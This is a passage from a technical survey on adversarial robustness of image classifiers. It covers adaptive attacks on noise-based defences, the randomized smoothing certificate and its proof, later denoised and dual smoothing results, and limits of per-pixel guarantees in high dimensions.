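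Dziedzic and Krishnan also tested adversarial examples against types of disturbance they were not designed for. On CIFAR-10, they designed examples to survive strong Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, and allowed the attack one round of adaptation. These examples reduced the accuracy of six different defences to between 3% and 47%. Examples designed to survive compression transferred poorly, and the other five defences kept 79% to 83% accuracy. With unlimited rounds of adaptation, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

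They conclude that these defences offer almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the network is also trained with the noise. With compression, for example, accuracy was as high as 50% at an L2 distortion of 0.4 when the attacker ignored the defence, but 0% when the attacker took it into account. Random self-ensemble, which trains with its noise, did much better. An attack that averaged over ten draws of the noise lowered its accuracy by only about 10% compared with an attack without averaging, and further draws added little. It resisted an adaptive Carlini and Wagner attack better than adversarial training did, but did worse against projected gradient descent, the attack used in that training. A network that combined both methods did better than adversarial training alone against both attacks.

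This robustness may be overstated. Dziedzic and Krishnan suspect that random self-ensemble also hides its gradients, in which case a better attack could lower its accuracy further. Like Liu and colleagues, they argue that combining several runs makes the defence worse under strong attacks.

### Training with noise and the limits of random defences

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that many random defences were even weaker than earlier attacks had suggested. They repeated several successful attacks from Athalye and colleagues and from Tramèr and colleagues, but used only one random draw per step. In most cases they compensated with smaller steps or more of them. The table gives the number of gradient calculations per image and the success rate.

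| Defence | With averaging | Success | Without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly switched-off units | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Noise-based detector | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The random cropping defence also uses a majority vote. According to the *Appendix* to the paper, the network labels 30 random crops of each image and the defence returns the most common label. An attack that used one crop at a time defeated this vote on 99% of the images.

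Gao and colleagues explain that an attack with many small steps already averages over the noise, because each step uses a new draw and the random errors partly cancel out. Averaging over several draws at each step helped only when the noise was strong. They tested this on ImageNet with a vote over 500 copies, using a network that Cohen and colleagues had trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. With 1,000 gradient calculations per image, the attack produced its target label for 40.3% of the images when it averaged over ten draws per step, and for 34.8% when it did not. The attack therefore failed to produce the target label on most images, although some of those may still have been misclassified, and a longer attack might have done better.

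Strong noise causes another problem, because the defender has to train the network on noisy images. This training makes the network more invariant to the noise, meaning that it more often gives an image the same label with and without noise. Perfect invariance would make the vote useless, since every noisy copy of an adversarial example would get the attacker's label.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The classifier decides by the input's sign, and the attacker can move the input by up to 1. The defender adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, moves the threshold from 0 to 1 to compensate for the shift, and takes a majority vote over many noise draws.

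| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Share of these still correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Noise, old threshold | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Noise, new threshold | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Noise, new threshold and vote | 84.1% | 59.4% |

In every row, the classifier labels 50% of all inputs correctly under attack, a figure found by multiplying the row's two percentages. The noise only added errors on unattacked inputs, which left fewer correct answers for the attacker to overturn. This made the classifier seem more robust until the vote removed the whole apparent gain. The result supports Gao and colleagues' view that such defences seem robust because of their mistakes.

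The example is less informative about the 2017 observation because it is one-dimensional. The boundary between the two classes is a single point, without the curvature that helps the vote in thousands of dimensions. Gao and colleagues prove that robustness falls as invariance rises, but only for this model.

They also found the trade-off in real networks. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they tested Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.5 and a defence that applies up to six random image operations, such as blurring and distorting, each with votes over 500 copies. Before the network was trained on the altered images, targeted attacks almost never succeeded against noise with σ of 0.3 or more. After training, accuracy on clean images improved, but the attacks succeeded much more often. Their success rate against the random image operations came close to 100%.

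This appears to contradict Dziedzic and Krishnan, who found that noise protects a network only if the network was trained with that noise, but the two studies measured different things. Dziedzic and Krishnan counted the images that a network labelled correctly under attack, so a network that can't recognise noisy images scores low. Gao and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeded, and for untargeted attacks they left out images the network already mislabelled. A network that mislabels noisy images can look robust by that measure, because a targeted attacker may find it hard to get any particular label from it. Training with noise lets the defender use stronger noise with less loss of accuracy, but it also makes the network's response to noise more regular, which an attacker can exploit.

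Random defences can still hinder an attacker who can't see inside the network and has to learn about it by submitting images. Each answer is partly random, which makes it hard to tell whether a small change to the image has helped. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests, an attack that uses only the returned labels failed against random self-ensemble even after 25,000 steps. Testing each change several times would help such an attacker, but it would take several times as many queries.

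In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) report no evidence that random changes to the input defend against attackers with full knowledge. They make one exception, for randomized smoothing, because its decisions come with a guarantee.

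## 2019: A guarantee for the majority vote

Until 2018, researchers judged the vote by making adversarial examples with known attacks and counting how many the noise undid. Such a test can't rule out a stronger attack. A proof that no change to the input, up to a given distance, can alter the result of the vote rules out every attack within that distance, including ones nobody has invented yet.

A defence with such a proof is called a certified defence. Several existed by early 2018, but they analysed the network itself, often layer by layer. Cohen and colleagues report that exact methods, which determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 units. Approximate methods were faster, but none worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. The majority vote doesn't need this analysis because its result depends only on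 how often each label comes up among the noisy copies, which a defender can estimate for a network of any size.

### Two earlier bounds

The first guarantee for a classifier of this type came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a theory about protecting the records in a database. A randomised calculation is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Let A(x) be the classifier's random output for the image x. They choose the noise so that, for every image x′ within a certain distance of x and every set S of possible outputs,

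P( A(x) ∈ S ) ≤ eᵃ · P( A(x′) ∈ S ) + b

The numbers a and b are small when the noise is strong compared with the distance. Ignoring b, an attacker can lower the leading label's average score by a factor of eᵃ at most, and raise another label's by the same factor. The leading label therefore stays ahead if its score p_A and the runner-up's score p_B satisfy

p_A > e²ᵃ · p_B + (1 + eᵃ) · b

Lecuyer and colleagues used this to produce the first certificates for ImageNet. Their system, PixelDP, correctly labelled 60% of the test images, with a guarantee that L2 changes of up to 0.1 would not alter those labels. Accuracy on clean images fell by 8.5 percentage points. To avoid retraining Google's large Inception network from scratch, they put a small noisy autoencoder in front of it and briefly fine-tuned Inception on the autoencoder's output.

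In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) found a larger guaranteed distance for the same noise. They used Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Moving the input by a distance L changes the distribution of its noisy copies by a divergence of αL²/(2σ²), where α can be chosen freely. Labelling the copies can't increase this divergence. Li and colleagues calculated the smallest divergence that could put a different label in the lead, so any L that produces a smaller one is safe.

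Cohen and colleagues then proved the largest bound that can be derived from the label shares alone. The table compares the three bounds for σ = 0.5, when 99% of the noisy copies get one label and 1% get another.

| Bound | Guaranteed L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 0.28 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.95 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.16 |

The vote is the same in all three rows, so the first two bounds understate how robust it is. But Li and colleagues point out that the third proof is difficult to extend beyond the L2 norm. With Laplace noise, their own method also gives a guarantee based on the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

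### The theorem

Suppose the base classifier f gives label A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and gives no other label to more than a share p_B. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Then the voting classifier g returns A for every input within an L2 distance of less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

from x. The function Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 are below 2.33.

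The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a neural network of any design or even a random function. It also works if p_B is unknown. All the other labels together have a share of at most 1 − p_A, and putting this in place of p_B simplifies the formula to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The radius grows with the share, but each step towards certainty adds less than the share might suggest:

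| Top label's share p_A | R for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

These distances are much smaller than the noise. On an ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × 388 = 194, about 167 times the radius of 1.16.

### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

When an attacker adds a change δ to x, the cloud of noisy copies keeps its shape but moves from x to x + δ. The defender knows only that f gave label A to a share p_A of the original cloud. To prove the theorem, Cohen and colleagues ask how small A's share of the shifted cloud could be.

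Imagine that the whole space consists of tiny cells, each with one label. Moving the cloud changes the probability that a copy lands in a given cell. For a cell at position z, the new probability is the old one multiplied by

exp( ( δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2 ) / σ² )

This factor depends only on how far the cell lies in the direction of the attack. Cells far ahead gain probability and cells behind lose it.

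Among all classifiers that give A a share p_A of the first cloud, the most vulnerable one assigns A to the cells with the smallest factors. Exchanging any of them for cells with larger factors and the same total probability in the first cloud would give A more votes after the attack. These cells fill one side of a plane perpendicular to δ, so the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary. This argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

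The rest of the proof takes place along a single line. For A to have a share p_A of the first cloud, the plane must be at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack brings the input closer to the plane by ‖δ‖, so A's share is now at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The same reasoning applies to any other label B, whose cells would all lie at the far end of the space in the direction of the attack. Its share can rise to at most

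Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ )

A is certain to stay ahead as long as the first number is larger than the second, which is true exactly when ‖δ‖ < R. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the guaranteed share falls as follows:

| L2 length of the change | Smallest possible share for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 1.16 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 |

These figures are exact for the worst classifier. Any change longer than R toward the plane alters its vote, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

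Many other classifiers are robust to changes larger than their certified radius. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the base classifier gives one label to a thin slab and another to everything outside it. With σ = 1 and a slab about 1.23 wide, 54% of the noisy copies of an input at the centre of the slab fall outside it. The outside label wins by even more everywhere else, so no change to the input can alter the vote. Yet the certified radius at the centre is only 0.1.

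Researchers have since found other proofs. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, build on one that is closer to Li and colleagues' approach. They use it to cover attackers who also corrupt the training data, a case where the Neyman–Pearson calculation is often too complicated.

### What the theorem guarantees for adversarial examples

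Suppose the vote gives a clean input x its true label, with a certified radius of R. The vote then also returns the true label for any adversarial example made from x with an L2 distortion below R, even though the base classifier misclassifies it. For these examples, the recovery that Cao and Gong observed in 2017 is certain.

The guarantee holds however the attacker made the example. A high-confidence attack, OptMargin and an attack that averages over the noise all add some δ to x, and the proof covers every δ shorter than R. All of these attacks can still succeed beyond that distance.

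This seems to contradict the earlier calculation for a flat boundary, where the vote never restores the true label, however close the adversarial example is. Suppose a clean input lies at a distance ρ from a flat boundary. The share of its copies that keep their label is Φ(ρ/σ), and the theorem turns this into

R = σ · Φ⁻¹( Φ(ρ/σ) ) = ρ

The certificate therefore ends exactly at the boundary and covers no adversarial examples, which all lie beyond it. Cohen and colleagues prove that with two labels and a flat boundary, the vote always agrees with the base classifier. The guarantee is correct here but adds nothing, because the base classifier already gave the right label to every input the guarantee covers.

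The certificate becomes useful when the boundary bends away from the clean input. In the earlier paraboloid example, with σ = 0.1 and a curvature of 0.02, a clean CIFAR-10 image lay just 0.05 in front of the boundary and kept its label in 99.98% of noisy copies. If there are only two labels, that percentage gives a certified radius of about 0.36, seven times the distance to the boundary. The vote therefore restores the true label of every adversarial example between 0.05 and 0.36 from the clean image. Along the axis of the paraboloid, the calculated true-label share falls to one half at almost exactly this radius, about 0.31 beyond the boundary.

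If the boundary bends towards the clean input instead, the vote can mislabel that input. The theorem then guarantees only that the vote will return the same wrong label for nearby inputs.

A defender sees only the input that arrives, which may already be adversarial. A certificate for that input covers the clean original only if the attacker's change was smaller than the certified radius. A large radius alone doesn't prove that the label is correct, because an attacker with no limit on distortion can push an image so far into a wrong region that the wrong label gets a large radius too.

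The theorem also doesn't account for most of what Cao and Gong saw. Even if 100,000 copies all agreed, Gaussian noise as strong as theirs on CIFAR-10 (a standard deviation of about 0.012) would give a certified radius of only about 0.04. Their targeted L2 examples had an average distortion of 0.19, yet the vote stopped nearly all of them. Their network's boundaries must have been more favourable to the vote than the worst case in the proof.

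### Prediction, certification and abstention

Cohen and colleagues estimate the label shares from samples, with separate procedures for choosing a label and for certifying a radius.

The prediction procedure labels n noisy copies and counts the votes for the two most common labels. It then calculates the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. If this probability is at most α, a limit chosen in advance, the procedure returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a label other than the true winner, g(x), is at most α. Suppose 62 of 100 copies of a digit get the label 0 and 30 get the label 6. A fair coin tossed 92 times would give a split at least this uneven about 0.11% of the time, so the procedure returns 0 with α = 1% but abstains with α = 0.1%.

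Certification takes many more copies, typically 100 to pick a candidate label and then a second batch of 100,000 to find a lower limit for that label's true share of the votes. The limit is correct with a probability of at least 1 − α. If it is above one half, the procedure uses it as p_A in σΦ⁻¹(p_A) to calculate the radius, and returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

The second batch has to be new because the candidate was chosen for doing well in the first, so its count there would be biased upward. With α = 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns a radius within which the vote can change. This risk comes only from the sampling, since the theorem itself holds with certainty.

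Sampling also limits the radius. Suppose all n copies get the same label. If the label's true share were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. The lower limit is the value of p at which this probability equals α, so

R = σ · Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

For α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is:

| Copies, all with the same label | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
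| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

Even if the base classifier gave every possible input the same label, 100,000 copies could not certify a distance of more than about 3.8σ. Stronger noise increases this limit far more effectively than extra copies do, as long as the base classifier can still recognise the noisy images.

An attacker can also try to make the prediction procedure abstain. The theorem guarantees only that the true label stays ahead, and the label's lead can be very small near the edge of the certified radius. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, a change of length 1.1 can lower the true label's share to 0.55. With 100 copies and α = 0.1%, the procedure would then almost always abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the label keeps a specified lead.

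A defender must calculate the radius from all the noisy copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines systems that count only some of the votes, such as those for copies the base classifier labels with high confidence. If such a system discards nine copies out of ten and one label gets 90% of the remaining votes, that label's share of all the copies may be only 9%. The theorem applies to shares of all the copies because the attacker's change can also affect which copies the system keeps.

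They give a simple example in which each input is a single number and σ = 1. The system keeps only copies below −1, which get one label, and copies above 1, which get the other. For an input of −0.1, 18.4% of all copies fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1, so the first label gets 57.6% of the votes that count. Using 57.6% in the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the vote changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away. Using the shares of all the copies gives

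R = ½ · ( Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136) ) = ½ · ( −0.9 + 1.1 ) = 0.1

which is correct. The system can keep its filter, but it must include the discarded copies in the total when it calculates the shares.

### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is large only if the classifier recognises noisy images. Strong Gaussian noise makes an image unlike anything in an ordinary training set. Lecuyer and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell to almost zero when they trained without the noise.

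Cohen and colleagues trained with the same σ that they used for the vote. Training with a different σ gave lower certified accuracy, and too little training noise seemed to be worse than too much. Training on noise let them use far stronger noise than Cao and Gong did. Even the weakest noise they tested on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.12, was about ten times as strong as Cao and Gong's.

Li and colleagues added a training penalty for any difference between the network's outputs for a noisy image and the clean one. This technique, called stability training, significantly increased the accuracy they could guarantee. On MNIST, with σ = 0.7, their classifier was guaranteed to label at least 51% of test images correctly under any attack with an L2 distortion below 1.4. Later systems often remove the noise with a separate denoiser before classification, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does.

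Gao and colleagues warned that training on noise could make the vote useless, but the theorem rules this out within the certified radius. If 99% of the copies of a clean image get the true label at σ = 0.5, most copies of any adversarial example within 1.16 of that image also get the true label. The network may have no adversarial examples within that distance, but if it does, noise undoes them. The warning still applies to larger distortions, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

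### The first ImageNet results

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network as the base classifier. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that get the correct label with a certified radius of at least a given size. The table shows the best result for each radius.

| L2 distance | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images |
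|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

(The summary table in the paper gives σ = 0.50 for the distance of 2.0. This looks like a misprint, since σ = 0.50 can't certify more than about 1.9 with 100,000 copies, and the paper's detailed results give σ = 1.00.)

The first row means that, for 49% of the images, no attack with a distortion below 0.5 could make the vote choose a wrong label, apart from the small risk of a sampling error. Another 18% got the correct label but had a smaller certified radius, so an attack within 0.5 might succeed on them. On the remaining 33%, the vote was wrong even without an attack, or the procedure abstained. Random guessing would label 0.1% of the images correctly.

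Stronger noise certifies larger distances but lowers accuracy on clean images. Sampling also limits the distance that can be certified. With σ = 0.50, certified accuracy was 29% at a distance of 1.5 but zero at 2.0.

Certifying one photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, while predicting a label with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. At σ = 0.25 and α = 0.1%, the prediction procedure with 100 copies labelled 65% of the photographs correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it labelled 69% correctly and abstained on 1%. It mislabelled more than half of the photographs it no longer abstained on, so using few copies reduces accuracy by less than the 12% abstention rate suggests.

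### Errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error

The theorem uses errors in random noise to work out how far an attacker has to go to change a vote. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use almost the same formula to find out how close adversarial examples are to the base classifier's clean inputs. If a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest error is at a distance of

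−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. The noise has a typical length of 5.54 on CIFAR-10, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of noisy copies and still have an adversarial example very close to the clean image.

Ford and colleagues compared this formula with neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a linear classifier. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. Individual images could also deviate a lot. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246.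 A targeted attack found one at 0.189, and an untargeted attack found a different wrong label at only 0.024.

These results are closer to what a flat boundary would produce than those of Sutton and colleagues, whose networks made far more errors in noise than a flat boundary allows. The attacks may explain part of the difference, since Sutton and colleagues searched along only one direction, while projected gradient descent can change direction at every step.

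Ford and colleagues also give a result that holds for any classifier, including those with curved boundaries. If the classifier mislabels at least 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which shows that among regions containing the same share of noisy copies, one with a flat boundary has the fewest copies within a given distance of it.

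The certified radius is also 0.23 for the same σ when 99% of the copies get the true label. An attacker who could alter each noisy copy separately could therefore make half of them wrong with changes of at most 0.23. But a real attacker must apply the same change to every copy, and unless the boundary is flat, different copies generally need changes in different directions. So the vote can withstand an attack even when small, separate changes could alter many of the individual votes.

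## 2020 to 2026: What the guarantee costs and how far it reaches

A certified radius is at most a few times σ, so a large radius requires strong noise. But strong noise hides the details that the base classifier needs to recognise an image. Since 2020 researchers have eased this trade-off, shown why the guarantee is weak against small changes to every pixel, and looked for ways to certify an image without labelling 100,000 noisy copies of it.

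### Removing the noise before classification

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and other researchers proposed in 2020, instead passes each noisy copy through a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the noise, before the classifier labels it. Each label counts as one vote. The theorem still holds because it covers any base classifier, and the denoiser and classifier together count as one. The guarantee therefore also covers attacks aimed at the denoiser.

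In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, so they learn to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. A single denoising step on each noisy copy is enough for the vote, and both the diffusion model and the classifier can be existing models.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, from December 2025, tested this method on ImageNet with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and a 305-million-parameter BEiT classifier. At σ = 0.5, with 10,000 noisy copies per image, the vote labelled 74.4% of unattacked images correctly and certified 52.4% at an L2 radius of 1.0. Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 57% and 37% with the same noise. Some of this gain may come from the larger classifier rather than the denoising.

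The trade-off remains. At σ = 1.0, accuracy on unattacked images fell to 56.0%. A denoiser can only estimate details that the noise has destroyed.

The results also depend on the set-up. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also combined a diffusion model with a BEiT classifier at σ = 0.5, but certified 51.6% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 64.4% in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

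### A noise level for each image

The best noise level varies between images. A classifier may recognise one image only under weak noise but still label another correctly under strong noise, which gives the second a larger radius. But a defender can't simply choose σ separately for each input, because the theorem compares two votes with the same noise, and an attacker's change to the image might also change the chosen σ. Some earlier methods avoided this problem by storing a region around each input and its noise level, but their results then depended on which images they had already processed.

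*Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses two votes instead. In the first, a network votes on noisy copies of the image to choose a noise level, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. This is itself randomized smoothing, so the chosen level has a certified radius. The second vote labels the image using noise at that level and has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. If the noise level cannot change within 0.9, and the label at that level cannot change within 1.2, no attack within 0.9 can change the result. Each vote gets half the permitted error probability, so the total risk of a false certificate stays at 0.1%.

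To train the first network, the researchers certified each training image at every noise level, using only 100 noisy copies, and recorded the radii. The training penalises a wrong choice of level according to how much it reduces the radius. If the three levels give radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a wrong choice reduces the radius by only 0.1, but if they give 0, 1.6 and 0, it loses the whole certificate.

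The tables compare fixed noise with two methods that choose the noise strength for each image. Multiscale, from 2024, tries the strongest noise first and moves to weaker noise if it can't certify the image. All the methods use diffusion models as denoisers and 10,000 noisy copies per vote. The classifier for CIFAR-10 is a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, and the one for ImageNet is BEiT. The columns give the share of images certified at each L2 radius, and a radius of 0 means only that the vote returned the correct label.

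| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| *Dual Randomized Smoothing* | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

| ImageNet | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
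|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| *Dual Randomized Smoothing* | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The two-vote method certifies more images than Multiscale at most radii. However, a defender who knows which radius matters can usually do better with fixed noise. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, for instance, σ = 0.25 certifies 57.0% of the images and the two-vote method only 45.3%, even though its classifier had extra training for the task. The two-vote method is more useful when no single radius matters most, because weak fixed noise certifies nothing at large radii and strong fixed noise loses accuracy at small ones. The two-vote method takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for a single vote.

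On CIFAR-10, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* improved on these recent figures when the first vote also chose between two classifiers, one tuned for σ = 0.25 and the other built for large radii.

### Small changes to every pixel

The certified radius is an L2 distance, but many attacks limit the change to each coordinate instead. If an attacker changes each of d coordinates by ε, the change has an L2 length of ε√d. A certificate with L2 radius R therefore covers every change of less than

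R / √d

per coordinate. The table converts three radii and gives the result in brightness levels, of which the full scale has 255.

| L2 radius | CIFAR-10 (3,072 coordinates) | ImageNet (150,528 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0090 (2.3 levels) | 0.0013 (0.3 levels) |
| 1.0 | 0.0180 (4.6 levels) | 0.0026 (0.7 levels) |
| 2.0 | 0.0361 (9.2 levels) | 0.0052 (1.3 levels) |

On ImageNet, an L2 radius of 1.0 doesn't cover changing every coordinate by one brightness level. Covering the common limit of 8 levels would require a radius of 12.2. If 99% of the noisy copies kept their label, σ would have to be about 5.2, which is five times the range from black to white and too much noise for any classifier to recognise much.

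In 2020 three groups asked whether a different kind of noise would help. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the input's d coordinates. An attacker who raises each coordinate by ε raises the sum by εd. If the noise in each coordinate is independent with standard deviation σ, much of it cancels out, and the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. The attacker can therefore change the vote once ε is comparable to σ/√d.

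Replacing the Gaussian noise makes little difference, because the sum of many independent draws approaches a bell curve. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the leading label gets 99% of the votes and another gets 1%, no symmetric, independent noise of strength σ can certify more than about 7.1σ/√d per coordinate. Gaussian noise already certifies 2.3σ/√d.

Uniform noise can certify a much smaller radius than Gaussian noise. If each coordinate of the noise lies between −b and b, no certificate based on the vote shares alone can have an L2 radius above 2b/√d, even if every noisy copy gets the same label. This is because the noisy copies fill a cube, and a small shift in all d coordinates moves most of the cube's volume outside its old position. For Cao and Gong's noise on CIFAR-10, with b = 0.02, the limit is about 0.0007, compared with about 0.04 for Gaussian noise of the same strength.

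In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that the noise is independent between coordinates. A guarantee for every base classifier requires the noisy copies of x and x + v to be hard to tell apart for every permitted change v. Otherwise some base classifier could give them different labels. If v changes each of the d coordinates by ε, its length is ε√d, so the noise has to spread at least roughly that far in the direction of v. At least d/2 of these changes are perpendicular to one another, so the noise has to be this wide in at least d/2 directions. Its variance per pixel must therefore grow in proportion to d.

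This result shows how fast the required noise grows, not exactly how much is needed. For changes of 8 levels on ImageNet and a lead of 50 percentage points, the bound requires an average standard deviation of about 0.6, while Gaussian noise would need 18. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the L2 radius by √d is almost optimal, but their constants leave room for considerable improvement.

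Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a similar limit even for noise that changes with the input, so choosing σ separately for each image doesn't avoid the problem. Their proof assumes only that inputs far apart can still be distinguished somehow after noise is added, and that the certificate uses only the label shares. A certificate that used more information about the base classifier could get past the limit. One earlier algorithm did use more information, but it was 100 times slower.

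The shape of the noise matters more for other norms. Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise worked best against attacks limited by the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates (the L1 norm). It certified 49% of ImageNet images at an L1 radius of 1.0 and 25% at 4.0, compared with 40% and 14% for Laplace noise.

The L2 guarantee doesn't have to shrink as images get larger. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which proposes a different method with a similar name, cites an upper limit on the L2 radius that contains the factor 5/√d and the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ at any image size. The difficulty is getting the classifier to recognise images with that much noise.

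### Discarding impossible noisy copies

A defender may also know which inputs are possible. For example, pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so a system might discard noisy copies with values outside this range. Khilji and colleagues showed that the usual formula can give a false radius if it uses label shares among only the remaining copies. They also proved that the formula is valid for these shares if the set of permitted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

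The convexity of the set of valid pixel values helps little in practice. If every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image is mid-grey and σ is 0.25, each noisy coordinate has a 95% chance of staying between 0 and 1. The chance that all 3,072 do so is about 1 in 10⁶², so the system would discard every copy it drew.

For sets that aren't convex, Khilji and colleagues can still use the shares among the remaining copies if they can prove a limit on how widely those copies spread. They tested this on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set with the same classes as CIFAR-10, using a filter that kept only copies in two narrow bands along one direction.

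| Certificate | Images certified at 0.2 | Images certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, with the limit on spread | 892 | 381 |
| Filter, counting discarded copies in the total | 725 | 0 |
| No filter | 948 | 529 |

Using the geometry of the permitted set improved the certificate for the filtered vote, but an ordinary vote without the filter had an even better one. The method also doesn't remove the limit on per-pixel guarantees.

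A faulty certificate can look far stronger than a valid one. Khilji and colleagues examined a released system that counts only copies labelled with more than 90% confidence. By its formula, 60% of CIFAR-10 test images had the correct label and a radius above 0.5, but a valid calculation for the same filtered vote gave 32%. Among 128 images selected without looking at the model's output, they confirmed 12 cases where the label changed inside the reported radius.

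### Certifying with fewer copies

Predicting a label usually takes few copies, but certifying a large radius takes many, because the defender has to show that nearly all copies get that label. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per photograph for 100,000 copies. At that rate, certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs would take a single graphics card about 1,500 hours.

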